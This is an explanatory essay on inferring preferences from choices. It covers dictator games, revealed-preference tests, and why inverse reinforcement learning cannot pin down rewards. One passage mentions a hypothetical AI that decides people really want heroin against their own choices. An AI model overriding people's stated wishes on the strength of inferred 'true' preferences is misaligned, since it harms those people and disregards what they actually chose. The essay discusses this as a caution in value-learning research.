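# Inferring a utility function from behaviour, and testing accounts of normative motives by experiment

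## What it means to infer a utility function from behaviour

A utility function ranks options by assigning each a number. An observer uses it to describe or explain an agent's choices by supposing that the agent picks the option with the highest number. Economists have long inferred such functions from choices in order to forecast what people will do at another price or under another rule. Computer scientists attempt something similar with inverse reinforcement learning (IRL), a family of methods that infer a person's goals from their behaviour. In both fields, many different functions fit the same choices. This problem is acute for normative motives (motives to do what one believes is right, fair or socially required), because a generous act can come from several of them or from none.

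### One gift, five explanations

An experimenter gives a person 10 units of money and tells her she may pass any whole number of them to a stranger, who has nothing, cannot reply and will never learn who she is. She passes 4 and keeps 6. Economists call this the dictator game, and the person who divides the money the dictator. *From Outcome-Based to Language-Based Preferences* (2022) notes that a dictator who wanted only money would keep all of it. Gifts like hers are not unusual, though. Engel (2011), in *Dictator games*, pooled 616 experiments and found an average gift of 28.3% of the money, with peaks at nothing and at half, according to *The dual-process approach to human sociality* (2019).

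She may have given 4 because she cares how the stranger fares. Fehr and Schmidt (2006), in *The Economics of Fairness, Reciprocity and Altruism*, define altruism as utility that rises with every unit another person receives, whether or not that person has done anything to earn it. If x is what she keeps and y is what the stranger ends up with, one such function is 0.6 ln x + 0.4 ln y, where the logarithms make each further unit count for a little less. Among all the ways to split 10, this function is highest when she gives 4.

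She may instead dislike inequality, in which case she values a unit for the stranger only while it narrows the gap between them. The function x − (x − y)²/8 also peaks when she passes 4 units. Passing a fifth would reduce her own payoff by 1 and remove a penalty of only one half.

A person can feel a duty to share without caring how much the stranger ends up with. *Do people expect different behavior from large language models* (2026) uses a utility function in which giving less than the social norm carries a psychological penalty. *Mathematical foundations of moral preferences* (2021) instead ties giving to personal norms, meaning what the giver herself thinks is right. If the norm is to give half, and g is the number of units she gives, the utility function x − (5 − g)²/2 also peaks at g = 4. This is the same as the inequality function, because the gap x − y in the 10-unit game always equals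 2(5 − g), which makes the two penalties equal for every possible gift. Repeating the game therefore cannot distinguish someone who dislikes inequality from someone who feels a duty to share.

She may also want to look fair to the experimenter, who can perhaps identify her even though the stranger cannot. The dictator experiment in *Direct Tests* therefore uses a double-blind procedure, in which neither the other subjects nor the experimenters can link a choice to a person. *Status maximization as a source of fairness in a networked dictator game* (2018) bases a whole model of giving on the wish for status, simulating dictators who maximise their social status.

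Alternatively, a player who shares may want only the money and have made a mistake. In the most serious version of this explanation, which Fehr and Schmidt discuss at length, she shares out of habit. People in ordinary life meet again and suffer later for being stingy, so they get used to sharing and do it even in a laboratory game where stinginess has no later consequences. Fehr and Schmidt accept that everyday norms shape play in the laboratory, but they find it hard to believe that people make systematic mistakes in games this simple. That reply works better against the idea that players misread the rules than against habit, since a person can understand the rules and still act as she always does.

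### What happens when the situation changes

The five explanations predict different choices once the experimenter changes the game. Suppose the stranger also starts with 10 units, and the experimenter triples whatever the dictator passes. The altruist with the function above now passes 2, because the stranger receives three units for each one she gives up. The inequality-averse dictator passes nothing, because the two start out equal and any gift would put the stranger ahead. A dictator who feels bound to hand over about half of any windfall still passes 4. *Direct Tests* uses part of this design, giving dictators and recipients equal endowments.

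| Why she gave 4 | Stranger also has 10, gifts triple | Nobody can trace the gift | Practice and a fuller explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Care for the stranger | 2 | 4 | 4 |
| Dislike of inequality | 0 | 4 | 4 |
| Felt duty to share half | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Wish to look fair | 4, if onlookers expect half | 0 | 4 |
| Confusion or habit | no firm prediction | no firm prediction | falls towards 0 |

Every unchanged 4 in the table depends on an exclusion restriction, a claim that some feature of the situation does not enter the utility function. If the claim is true, changing only that feature cannot change the choice. The altruist's function, for example, has no term for onlookers, so if she gives less after they leave, the function is wrong or at least incomplete.

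Experimenters can study duty as a motive by rewording the instructions while keeping the payoffs the same. *Mathematical foundations of moral preferences* reviews work by Capraro and Vanzo, who used morally loaded wording in a dictator game. They could explain the resulting shifts in behaviour by changes in what people personally thought was right.

The effect of adding options is subtler. Suppose both people start with some money of their own, and the dictator can only give in one game but can also take in another. If she cares only about final holdings and liked giving 4 best among the old options, she will either still give 4 or choose one of the new options. She has no reason to switch to giving 1. Someone who wants to look decent might well switch, because giving 1 looks kinder when she could have taken money instead. Zhang and Ortmann (2014), who rechecked Engel's data, found that the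 option to take lowers giving. But we can't tell from an average which dictators changed their choices, and some of the fall may come from people who would have given nothing anyway and now take money.

### Reward, policy and decision rule

A person's policy completely describes what she does in every state, where a state includes everything that might matter, such as how much money there is, who already has what, who is watching, and how the experimenter worded the instructions. A single gift, such as passing 4 in the 10-unit game, is only one entry in this policy. When decisions follow one another, the utility function takes the form of a reward function, which assigns a number to each action in each state, and these numbers are summed over time. In a game with one move, the reward function and the utility function are equivalent.

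What she values is connected to what she does by a process called the decision rule here, which turns a reward function into a policy and includes her mistakes and biases. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) call it the planner in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*. They describe a human being as a pair, one decision rule and one reward function, and call a pair compatible with a policy if applying the rule to the reward function yields exactly that policy.

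The decision rule matters even for a single gift. A dictator who values only the money she keeps will pass 0 if she always picks the best option. A common assumption in IRL is that people are noisily rational, choosing each option with a probability proportional to the exponential of its value. Under that rule, she passes exactly 4 about one time in ten if each extra unit she keeps makes a split about 10% more likely, and about one time in a hundred if each unit makes it 2.7 times as likely. An observer who sees one gift of 4 and assumes she always picks the best option will wrongly conclude that she is generous.

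To rationalise behaviour is to find a utility function under which the observed choices are the best available. A function that assigns 1 to whatever the person did and 0 to everything else always achieves this. Because the method works for any conduct, even that of a creature that only twitches, an example from AI Impacts' *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, the result is uninformative. The post *a simple toy coherence theorem* traces the problem to the theorist's freedom to attach rewards to every moment, which makes any policy optimal for some rewards. If only the final state can have value, some policies can no longer be rationalised.

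Fehr and Schmidt recall a strong convention among economists against explaining puzzles by changing the preferences they attribute to people, because the "right" preferences can explain anything. They think the convention made sense when nobody could examine preferences rigorously, but is no longer justified now that experiments make this possible. A utility function should be judged by the choices it rules out, and adjusting it to fit behaviour afterwards provides very weak evidence for it.

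### Three senses of "right"

An observer who settles on one utility function and calls it the right one can mean that it best predicts the person's behaviour, that it describes his actual motives, or that it is what he or other people ought to promote. These can be three very different functions, as in the case of a smoker who wants to quit.

Suppose a man who smokes a packet a day buys nicotine patches on Sunday and tells his sister that he is done, then lights up at noon on Monday. A utility function that puts a high value on any cigarette within reach predicts his behaviour on Mondays well enough, but as an account of his motives it leaves out the wish to quit that led him to buy the patches.

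One well-known bias can explain both days without any change in the smoker's values. In a 2020 interview on AXRP, a podcast about AI safety research, Rohin Shah gives the standard example of hyperbolic discounting, in which people discount the future more steeply than is plausibly rational. Suppose a cigarette is worth 4 to the smoker when he smokes it, going without is worth 11 three days later, and he divides every value by one plus the number of days he has to wait. At noon on Sunday, Monday's cigarette counts for 2 and abstaining for 2.2, so he sincerely plans to quit. At noon on Monday, the cigarette counts for 4 and abstaining for 2.75, so he smokes.

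A friend or a doctor could know all of the smoker's motives and still not know what they should promote. Most people would side with the Sunday smoker. But if he is ninety and has a few months left, the cigarettes may be among the better things in his day, and he may want to quit mainly because his sister disapproves. Armstrong and Mindermann connect their argument to Hume's point that statements about what is the case do not by themselves imply what ought to be.

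Writers on the subject often shift between these senses. The post *distinctions when discussing utility functions* tries to separate them, using "empirical" for a function calculated from observations and "prescriptive" for a guess at what someone's function should be. But its "descriptive" functions include both a pattern in behaviour and a program that actually runs inside the agent, and the smoker's case depends on the difference between the two.

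Which sense matters depends on the use. An imitator of the smoker needs only good predictions. *What is ambitious value learning?* describes a different aim, which is to learn a function that captures "what humans care about" so that an AI system can serve people better than they serve themselves. Perfectly predicting Monday's cigarette does not help with this. Commenters on the post disagree about whether such a "true" function exists. One proposes ranking all possible courses of action, taking the best, and finding a function for which it is optimal. Another objects that the proposal depends entirely on what "best" means, and that he knows of no way to operationalise it. The objection seems correct, though it does not show that all rankings are equally good.

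### What an experiment can separate, and what it cannot

Some rival functions agree on all the data so far but differ in a situation that nobody has yet observed. For example, the inequality and duty functions agree throughout the 10-unit game, but their predictions differ by 4 units when the stranger starts with 10 of his own. An experiment can separate them if their defenders commit to predictions beforehand. After a gift of 0, a defender of duty could say that nobody feels bound to share with a stranger who is already as well off. To rule out this explanation, experimenters have to measure the norm separately from the gift.

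Other rival accounts agree on every possible choice. This is sometimes harmless. For example, doubling every number in a utility function changes neither the ranking of options nor any decision based on that ranking. But the difference matters if one dictator maximises a function and another *minimises* its negative. Both make the same gift in every possible game, although the first always gets the outcome she values most and the second always gets the one she values least.

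The same problem arises with the smoker. On one account, he values both his cigarettes and the Sunday ritual with the patches, and acts sensibly on both. On the other, he wants to quit and fails. If the second account can attribute a mistake to him wherever one is needed, it will predict the same behaviour as the first. Armstrong and Mindermann prove that any reward function is compatible with any policy when nothing restricts the decision rule, and argue that a preference for simple explanations does not solve the problem. Inferring what someone values also requires what they call a normative assumption, about what the person values or what counts as a mistake, which behaviour alone cannot supply.

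*Strong implication of preference uncertainty*, a companion post to their paper, compares the problem to one from physics. No observation could favour general relativity over a theory in which invisible angels push every particle exactly as general relativity requires. This does not matter for prediction, because both theories predict the same things. It matters a great deal for preferences, because a helper should fetch the smoker's cigarettes under one account of what he wants and hide them under the other. A commenter on the post adds that an AI system might conclude that people really want heroin and are making a mistake by not trying it.

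Which of these two problems a researcher faces depends on their assumptions. Researchers call a quantity identifiable if unlimited data of a given kind would determine it under stated assumptions. If we assume the discounting formula and the values above, the smoker who wants to quit should be willing to pay a little on Sunday to have Monday's cigarettes locked away, and a contented smoker would not, so behaviour can distinguish them. It no longer can if we allow that the contented smoker might simply like having a lock, and leave the other smoker's decision rule equally unrestricted.

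Asking him is an obvious and sensible remedy, but his answer is also behaviour. It is evidence of what he wants only if we assume that people are neither mistaken nor just being polite when they talk about how they want their lives to go. The discussion of ambitious value learning explicitly treats this assumption as a model of human error that is better than most but may be wrong.

### Kinds of motive

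Experiments on giving mostly aim at the tractable cases, and they distinguish outcome-based motives from act-based and intention-based ones. An outcome-based motive depends only on the results of a choice, such as who gets how much. An act-based motive attaches to the action itself, whatever its results. The dutiful dictator, for example, wants to have shared. An intention-based motive depends on what others meant or expected, not only on what they did. Fehr and Schmidt's example is reciprocity, which is kindness in return for acts one perceives as kind. The stranger in the dictator game does nothing that could be kind or unkind, so reciprocity gives the dictator little reason to treat him well or badly, although she may still mind giving him less than she thinks he expects.

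Motives can also be divided by what sustains them. An intrinsic motive is a motive to do something for its own sake, and it needs no reward, sanction or observer. An extrinsic motive depends on a separate reward, a sanction or the opinion of others.

These two divisions are independent. Care for the stranger and a felt duty to share are both intrinsic motives, but the first is outcome-based and the second is act-based. A dictator who evens out the money because the experimenter pays a bonus for equal final holdings has an extrinsic, outcome-based motive, and one who shares because onlookers admire sharing has an extrinsic, act-based motive. So if a dictator still gives 4 under a double-blind procedure, the wish to look fair becomes a poor explanation of the gift, but the relative plausibility of care for the stranger and duty doesn't change.

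## What consistency tests on choices can and cannot show

An economist can test whether any single utility function could explain someone's choices before asking which one does. Paul Samuelson started this work in 1938 with the theory of revealed preference. A buyer who takes one bundle of goods when he could have afforded another reveals, from the choice alone, that he prefers the one he took. If he reveals a preference for A over B on one day and for B over A on the next, no fixed utility function accounts for both choices.

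### Two days at a fruit stall

Suppose apples cost 1 and oranges cost 2. A buyer spends 10 on 2 apples and 4 oranges, written (2,4), when he could have had (4,2) for 8. The next day the prices are swapped, and he spends 10 on (4,2) when he could have had (2,4) for 8. Each day he turned down a bundle that would have left him 2 to spend on more fruit. If he likes having more fruit, he must strictly prefer (2,4) to (4,2) and also (4,2) to (2,4). *Altruistic Preferences in the Dictator Game* (Xue and Ohtsubo, 2020) uses the same example with prices in yen.

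If he swaps the purchases, he buys (4,2) at prices (1,2) and (2,4) at prices (2,1). He spends 8 each day, and the other bundle would have cost 10. Neither purchase shows him turning down the other bundle, so there is no contradiction.

Without the assumption that he likes having more fruit, a function that assigns 1 to whatever he bought and 0 to everything else could rationalise any behaviour. The assumption rules out this function because it would rank (4,2) above the same bundle with an extra apple.

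### Afriat's theorem

Samuelson's weak axiom forbids contradictions between two purchases. A buyer can also contradict himself over a longer loop, preferring A to B, B to C and C to A. The generalised axiom of revealed preference (GARP) covers loops of any length. If a chain of purchases reveals that a buyer likes A at least as much as Z, GARP requires that he never buy Z when A would have cost strictly less.

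Let xₖ be the bundle he buys on occasion k and pₖ the prices he faces, so pₖ·y is what bundle y would have cost him then. xₖ R y means that pₖ·y ≤ pₖ·xₖ, and xₖ P y means that pₖ·y < pₖ·xₖ. GARP holds if no chain of observed bundles x₁ R x₂ R … R xₘ has xₘ P x₁.

Sydney Afriat proved in 1967 that a finite set of purchases satisfies GARP exactly when some well-behaved utility function rationalises it, where "well-behaved" means continuous and increasing in every good. Echenique (2019), in *New Developments in Revealed Preference Theory*, gives the step that connects the two. We look for a utility number Vₖ for each purchase, and a positive number λₖ for what an extra unit of money was worth on that occasion, such that for every pair of purchases j and k

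Vⱼ ≤ Vₖ + λₖ(pₖ·xⱼ − pₖ·xₖ).

Bundle j can then be better than bundle k only if it would have cost more on occasion k, and by no more than the extra money was worth. For the contradictory buyer, this requires both V₁ ≤ V₂ − 2λ₂ and V₂ ≤ V₁ − 2λ₁, so each bundle would have to be worse than the other, which is impossible. After the swap, both minus signs become plus signs, and the inequalities hold if, for example, each V is 0 and each λ is 1.

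These numbers also give a utility function, which is the smaller of a + 2o and 2a + o for a apples and o oranges. A buyer with 8 to spend at prices (1,2) cannot afford a bundle with a + 2o above 8, so his utility cannot exceed 8. The bundle (4,2) gives him exactly 8, so it is a best choice. The same reasoning explains (2,4) on the other day.

### Many functions, and no reasons

The product a × o explains the swapped purchases equally well, since it also peaks at (4,2) on the first day and at (2,4) on the second. But the two functions differ on whether the buyer would give up (4,2) for (7,1), a trade that raises the first function from 8 to 9 and lowers the product from 8 to 7. More purchases at other prices would narrow the range of possible functions, though a finite number of purchases will generally leave many.

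Some properties of the utility function can't be inferred from purchases, however many we collect. Echenique notes that if any utility function without a satiation point fits a finite dataset, then an increasing and concave one also fits. A concave function assigns a mix of two bundles a value at least as high as the corresponding average of their separate values. So assuming concavity doesn't affect whether a dataset passes Afriat's test, and the result is not evidence for or against the assumption.

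We also don't know why he bought the fruit. He might be shopping for a sick neighbour, following a doctor's orders or trying to impress the stallholder. The same purchases give the same test result, whatever his reason.

### How easily could he have passed?

Passing a consistency test is good evidence of a stable utility function only if someone without one would probably have failed. Suppose our buyer has 10 to spend each day and picks a point on that day's budget line at random. He contradicts himself only if each day's purchase would have cost less than 10 at the other day's prices. A third of each budget line meets that condition, so he fails one time in nine and passes the other eight without having a stable utility function.

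The test's power against random choice is the chance that random choices would fail it, a benchmark that Stephen Bronars proposed in 1987. This power depends on how the budgets cross. If prices stay fixed and only income changes, the power is zero, because the smaller budget lies entirely inside the larger one and no two purchases can contradict each other. Ordinary dictator games have this problem whatever the stake, because giving one unit always costs the giver one unit.

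Gauthier, Malhotra and Troccoli Moretti (2026), in *A Frequentist Approach to Revealed Preference Analysis*, compare a shopper who passes a consistency test after ten grocery trips to a student who guesses his way through a ten-question exam. They calculate how many randomly drawn budgets are enough to detect, with a chosen probability, a buyer whose behaviour is a given distance from any utility maximiser's. In their simulations, detecting small departures from utility maximisation in general took large samples, but tests of expected utility, a much more specific theory, needed only modest ones. The calculation assumes a known limit on how sharply purchases respond to prices, which they admit may be hard to establish in practice.

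Real buyers often fail the test by a little, so researchers measure how badly they fail. Afriat's index is the largest fraction to which we can shrink every budget and have no contradiction left between the choices. Our first buyer scores 0.8, because each rejected bundle cost 8 when he spent 10. Many researchers follow Hal Varian's suggestion and treat anything above 0.95 as close enough to consistent. The Houtman–Maks index is the number of purchases we would have to throw out to remove every contradiction, which here is one.

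Chen, Lanier and Quah (2024), in *Goodness-of-fit and utility estimation*, prove that any index of how consistent a buyer's choices are must either jump when the data barely change or give a perfect score to some inconsistent buyers. Suppose someone buys (2,5) at prices (1,2) and (4,4) at prices (2,1), spending 12 each time. His choices are inconsistent, but only just, because (4,4) would have cost exactly 12 on the first occasion. If he had bought slightly less of the first good on the second occasion and spent the money on the second good, the inconsistency would have vanished. An index that never jumps, such as Afriat's, must therefore give his original choices a perfect score. This affects how we should read the experiment on giving below.

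### When is an apple the same apple?

All of this assumes that an apple on the first day is the same good as an apple on the second. A defender of the contradictory buyer could deny this and say that he wanted oranges on the first day and apples on the second. If utility can depend on the occasion, no two choices involve the same options, so nobody can contradict himself. Letting utility depend on the menu or the act of choosing also removes the contradiction when the menu or the act differs between choices. Hudík's *When x Becomes x′* points out that choice theorists have no systematic account of when an option stays the same, and rely on intuition and modelling skill.

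People can have sensible reasons for choices that fail a consistency test. *Internal Consistency of Choice* (Sen, 1993) describes a dinner guest who would take an apple from a basket of two but takes nothing when only one is left, because she is being polite. Adding an apple reverses her choice between an apple and nothing, which violates the standard consistency conditions. In another of Sen's cases, someone accepts an invitation to tea from a distant acquaintance but stays at home if the acquaintance also offers cocaine, because he learns something about the acquaintance from the offer.

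Schenone (2024), in *Disentangling Revealed Preference From Rationalization by a Preference*, recalls a case from Luce and Raiffa. A diner picks chicken over steak tartare, but switches to the steak when he sees frog legs on the menu, because they suggest a good kitchen. Like the tea drinker, he has learned something. The guest's case is different because the change was in which choices count as decent, and she learned nothing about apples.

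Sen concludes that we cannot tell whether choices are consistent without referring to something outside them, "such as objectives, values, or norms". In *Is the Idea of Purely Internal Consistency of Choice Bizarre?* (1996), he still sees practical reasons to use consistency conditions, but thinks any defence of them must appeal to something external. In *Maximization and the Act of Choice* (1997), he adds that preferences may depend on the process of choosing, including who chooses. For example, a dictator might accept all 10 units from a coin toss but be unwilling to award them to herself.

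Bossert and Suzumura (2008), in *External Norms and Rationality of Choice*, try to allow for manners while still requiring consistent choices. They list the options that a norm forbids in each menu, such as the last apple, and require the person to choose the best of what remains. The polite guest passes this test because she chooses an apple over nothing whenever the norm allows it. But they place almost no limits on what the norm can forbid. If we may invent the norm after seeing the choices, we can forbid everything the person did not choose, and everyone passes. The test is informative only if we have independent evidence for the norm.

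In *Weighing Goods* (1991), the philosopher John Broome proposed that we treat two outcomes as different only if they differ in a way that makes it rational to prefer one to the other. Taking the last apple is rude and taking one of two is not, so the guest's apples count as different outcomes. An orange on Monday and an orange on Tuesday count as the same outcome, unless something about the days gives a reason to care. This restriction stops us from explaining away every inconsistency by redescribing the outcomes, but it requires a judgement about which preferences are reasonable, which is a normative assumption of the kind Armstrong and Mindermann say behaviour cannot supply. It also suits judgements of rationality better than descriptions of motives. A superstitious man who never eats oranges on Fridays may have no good reason for it, but a description of his motives should still mention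 Fridays.

Faruk Gul and Wolfgang Pesendorfer take the opposite view in *The Case for Mindless Economics* (2008). They were answering economists who wanted to bring brain data and psychology into economics, but their reply applies here too. They argue that economic models are about choices, and that a utility function summarises those choices without describing any mental process, so evidence about feelings or neurons cannot refute the models.

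I think this reply is right for forecasting. Economists can settle whether Monday's orange and Tuesday's are the same good by checking which description better predicts new purchases, and a description that treats every occasion as unique predicts nothing. But the reply does not help someone who wants to know why the guest left the apple, such as a friend deciding whether to urge her to take it.

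### Buying a stranger's income

Andreoni and Miller (2002), in *Giving According to GARP*, applied the test to generosity. They treated a dictator's payoff and the stranger's payoff as two goods, and varied the price of giving. In a typical task, a student divided 60 tokens between herself and a stranger. Each token was worth 1 point if she kept it and 2 points if she passed it on, and each point paid 10 cents. Giving the stranger a point therefore cost her half a point.

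The 176 subjects all came from economics courses. Those in the first four sessions faced eight such tasks, and those in the fifth and last faced eleven. The number of tokens ranged from 40 to 100 and the price of giving from a quarter to 4, which made many of the budgets cross. Afterwards the experimenters picked one task at random and paid it out, with another randomly chosen subject as the stranger. The students gave more when giving was cheap. They passed an average of 8.0 out of 40 tokens when giving a point cost 3 points, and 12.8 when it cost a third of a point. In a review, Eckel (2021) concludes that gifts respond to price and endowment much as ordinary purchases do.

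Andreoni and Miller report that over 98% of subjects chose consistently with utility maximisation, but that figure allows for small violations. Of the 176 subjects, 18 broke at least one of the revealed preference axioms, so about 90% were strictly consistent. Fourteen of the 18 still scored a perfect 1 on Afriat's index, because an arbitrarily small change to their choices would have removed the contradiction. Only three subjects scored below 0.95.

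Even the stricter figure is impressive, because random choices usually fail the test. When Andreoni and Miller simulated 50,000 subjects choosing at random, 78.1% failed on the eight budgets and 94.7% on the eleven. They also built artificial subjects by drawing each answer from those that real subjects had given to the same task. Of these, 76.4% failed on the eight budgets and 85.7% on the eleven. So the consistency comes from each person sticking to their own pattern, not merely from everyone giving sensible-looking answers. People do not always do this well in the laboratory. Andreoni and Miller cite experiments by Sippel in which 95% of subjects violated GARP when choosing among goods such as Coca-Cola and video games.

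Three simple functions exactly described the choices of 43% of subjects. In the table, x is the subject's own payoff and y is the stranger's. The two middle columns show how many of 60 tokens each type passes. The final column adds the subjects whose choices came closest to that type without matching it exactly.

| Type | Utility function | Kept token pays 1, passed token pays 2 | Kept token pays 2, passed token pays 1 | Exact fit | Exact or closest fit |
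|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selfish | x | 0 | 0 | 22.7% | 47.2% |
| Equalising | smaller of x and y | 20 | 40 | 14.2% | 30.4% |
| Total-maximising | x + y | 60 | 0 | 6.2% | 22.4% |

An average across these people would describe hardly any of them. In the two tasks in the table, when giving is more expensive, the equaliser gives more tokens because it takes more to make the two payoffs equal, while the total-maximiser switches from giving everything to giving nothing.

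The last session also tested whether subjects always want more money for both themselves and the stranger. The experimenters fixed how many tokens each person held, and the subject chose what every token was worth, from 0 to 10 cents. Eight of the 34 subjects sometimes chose less than 10 cents, which reduced both people's earnings. They did this mostly when the stranger held more tokens than they did. The choices of four of these eight still fitted a stable ranking with convex preferences, which favour mixtures over extremes, but more money did not always rank higher.

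Xue and Ohtsubo ran the eleven tasks with Japanese students, and 85% of 78 subjects in one study and 81% of 58 in another had no GARP violations. But equalisers made up 72.7% of classified subjects in the first study and 50.0% in the second, where the stakes were higher. They observe that people who simply follow a rule of splitting equally would also pass the test. People who share out of habit would pass too, so consistency is good evidence against random confusion but not against habit as an explanation.

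The equalisers' motives are just as uncertain. Varying the price of giving distinguishes a student who evens out the payoffs from one who maximises the total, but dislike of inequality, a felt duty to share equally and a wish to look fair can all produce the same eleven answers.

Andreoni and Miller's framework allows for this, because utility can also depend on features of the game such as anonymity. They held those features fixed and left varying them to later work. They mention two double-blind dictator experiments in which the average gifts were 9.2% and 15%, compared with 23% in their own tasks with a price of 1. They leave both out of their comparison because the double-blind procedure seems to change the situation so much. A student who would keep everything if nobody could trace her choices might still have passed their consistency test without a single violation.

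## What behaviour reveals when the decision rule is known

A consistency test shows at best that some utility function explains a person's choices. Inverse reinforcement learning is meant to recover the function itself, usually from long sequences of choices in which each action changes what the person can do next. The observer has to assume a decision rule. Many reward functions fit the choices even if the assumed rule is exactly right, the data are unlimited and the observer knows where every action leads.

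### A perfectly rational agent

Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell introduced IRL in 2000, starting with an agent that always takes an action of the highest value. The value of an action is the reward it brings at once plus everything that follows if the agent keeps choosing well. If r is the reward, s the current state, a the action and s′ the next state, then

Q(s,a) = r(s,a) + γE[V(s′)].

V(s′) is the value of the best action in the next state, and E averages over the states that might come next. The discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count less.

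If the reward is zero everywhere, every action has a value of zero, so all actions are equally good. A reward function under which the agent cares about nothing therefore fits any behaviour.

Less trivial utility functions can also fit the same behaviour. Suppose a diner always orders soup from a menu of soup, salad and liver. We learn that she likes soup best, but not whether she prefers salad to liver. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, prove that this problem arises unless there is only one state and two actions. In all other cases, some reward functions agree on all the best actions but rank the other policies differently.

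Ng and Russell proposed choosing a reward function under which the observed behaviour beats every alternative by a margin, which excludes the zero function. The main objection is that real demonstrations are noisy and sometimes poor, so we should not expect them to beat every alternative (recounted in Rawat and Rust's 2026 survey, *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*).

Some of the ambiguity, such as the scale of the rewards, is harmless. Adding a constant to every reward is also harmless if the process never ends, because every policy gains the same amount. If the agent can end the process, though, a large enough constant could make it continue when it would otherwise stop. The ambiguity matters when two reward functions produce the same behaviour in the environment we observed but different behaviour in another.

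### What noise reveals

The noisily rational dictator described earlier followed the Boltzmann rule. In a sequential problem, this rule gives action a the probability

π(a|s) = exp(βQ(s,a)) / Σ_b exp(βQ(s,b)),

where the sum runs over all the actions b available in state s. The higher the positive number β is, the more reliably the person takes the best action.

An observer can learn more from a noisy diner than from a perfect one. Suppose she orders soup on 60% of her visits, salad on 30% and liver on 10%. If β is 1, soup is worth ln 2 (about 0.69) more to her than salad, and salad ln 3 (about 1.10) more than liver. The zero function now falsely predicts that she orders each dish a third of the time.

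Researchers disagree about why her orders vary. Economists usually assume that she always picks the dish she values most, but that each dish's value includes a passing whim only she can observe. In maximum causal entropy, a popular machine-learning model, she instead gets a bonus for keeping her choices unpredictable. An early Bayesian version of IRL treated the variation as error.

In *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL*, Kang (2026) proves that the first two accounts predict the same choice probabilities for any given reward function and discount factor. The proof assumes that the whims are independent draws from a Gumbel distribution (a lopsided bell curve) with mean zero and unit scale, and that the bonus for unpredictability has a weight of one. For a single meal, the error account predicts these probabilities too.

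So we can't tell a whim from a slip by watching the diner, however often she eats there. As with the smoker, the difference matters to anyone who wants to help. A waiter should bring the liver if she ordered it on a whim, and check with her if she ordered it by mistake.

### One missing number per state

Suppose there are S states and K actions in each. The action probabilities in each state add up to 1, so a policy supplies K − 1 independent numbers per state, or S(K − 1) in total. The reward function has SK unknown numbers. Even an observer who knows β, where every action leads and the discount factor therefore has S fewer equations than unknowns, one for each state.

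The observer can infer the differences between the values of actions in a state, but not the overall level of value there. If β is 1, the logarithm of the ratio between two actions' probabilities equals the difference between their values. The observer can't infer the level from choices made in other states either, because a person who goes out of her way to reach a state may want what awaits her there, or she may enjoy the trip.

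Let Φ be a function that assigns any number we like to each state. Potential shaping replaces the reward function r with

r′(s,a) = r(s,a) + γE[Φ(s′)] − Φ(s).

Ng, Harada and Russell proved in 1999 that adding γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward for each move from state s to state s′ leaves the optimal policies unchanged, where Φ assigns a number to each state. Each step adds γΦ(s′) for the state the person enters, and the next step subtracts Φ(s′), which after discounting is the same amount. Over an endless sequence, the added terms all cancel except −Φ for the starting state, which the person's choices can't change.

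Skalse and Abate prove that potential shaping is also the only ambiguity left under the Boltzmann rule, if rewards depend only on the state and the action. The same holds for the maximum-entropy rule.

In the maximum-entropy model, setting Φ equal to the person's value function turns the reward for each action into log π(a|s), the logarithm of how often she takes it in that state. Rawat and Rust point out that this reward function always fits perfectly. It is as uninformative as a function that assigns 1 to whatever a person did.

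### A button that stops working

Suppose a person is at one of two places, A or B, and can either stay or press a button that moves her to the other. She gets 1 unit of reward for staying at B and nothing for anything else, and her discount factor is 0.9. We then apply potential shaping with Φ(A) = 0 and Φ(B) = 10.

| Place and action | True reward | Shaped reward | Value under true reward | Value under shaped reward |
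|---|---|---|---|---|
| At A, stay | 0 | 0 | 8.1 | 8.1 |
| At A, move | 0 | 9 | 9 | 9 |
| At B, stay | 1 | 0 | 10 | 0 |
| At B, move | 0 | −10 | 8.1 | −1.9 |

Under both reward functions, moving is better by 0.9 at A and staying is better by 1.9 at B. The two functions therefore give the same best policy and the same noisy one. If β is 1, the person moves on 71% of her turns at A and stays on 87% of her turns at B.

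Then the button at A breaks, and pressing it leaves her where she is. She can no longer reach B and both actions give her 0, so she doesn't care which she takes. But an agent that has learned the shaped function, stored as one number for each state and action, still gets 9 for every useless press. Under the Boltzmann rule, it would fail to press only about once in 8,100 turns.

This does no harm if pressing the button doesn't lower the person's utility. Suppose each press at A lowers it by 1 unit. She would still have pressed a working button, because getting to B is worth 9 to her, but she would not want a broken one pressed. The agent's shaped reward for pressing would fall only from 9 to 8, so it would keep pressing the broken button and make her worse off.

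The agent could store a separate reward for each combination of state, action and next state. A press that left the agent at A would then earn a shaping term of 0.9Φ(A) − Φ(A), which is 0. The general problem remains, however, because the observer never saw a press fail, so the data don't limit the reward the agent might attach to a failed press.

A learned utility function can contain hidden errors even about outcomes the observer has seen. For example, a button might work half the time, and the learned function might wrongly add 1,000 when it works and subtract 1,000 when it fails. These amounts cancel on average, so they don't affect behaviour. But if the button starts to work 51% of the time, they add 20 to the average value of a press. With larger amounts, a smaller change in the odds would have the same effect.

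Skalse and Abate prove a general result of this kind. If the effects of actions change, even in a single state, any policy the person might have shown is compatible with two reward functions that are as far apart as the paper's distance measure allows. In the new environment, those functions rank policies in opposite or nearly opposite order. This is a worst-case result. A method that favours small and simple rewards might do much better, but the improvement would come from that built-in preference and not from the data.

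### What restores the missing numbers

Watching the person after the button breaks solves the problem in this example. Both actions at A now lead back to A, so how often she presses depends only on the difference between two immediate rewards. If she presses half the time, the two rewards are equal. This excludes the shaped function and any other function made with a Φ that gives A and B different numbers. A Φ that is the same everywhere only adds a constant. Rawat and Rust cite a general proof by Cao and colleagues (2021) that behaviour in two environments determines the rewards up to a constant if the effects of actions differ enough between them.

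This works only if the person knows that the button is broken, because otherwise she will go on pressing it and seem to enjoy pressing it. She also has to want the same things before and after it breaks, which is an exclusion restriction. The environments need to differ substantially too. If the button failed only once in a hundred presses, the two reward functions would differ in effect by 0.09 per press instead of 9, and telling them apart would take far more data.

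An observer can also compare people who differ in patience, instead of changing the environment. Suppose a second person has the same true rewards but a discount factor of 0.5. She would press the working button at A on 62% of her turns, whereas the shaped function predicts 99%, so her behaviour would rule that function out. According to Rawat and Rust, Yao and colleagues (2024) show that an observer can identify both rewards and discount factors by watching experts with different planning horizons. This method assumes that the two people want the same things, which is hard to accept when the study is about differences in what people want.

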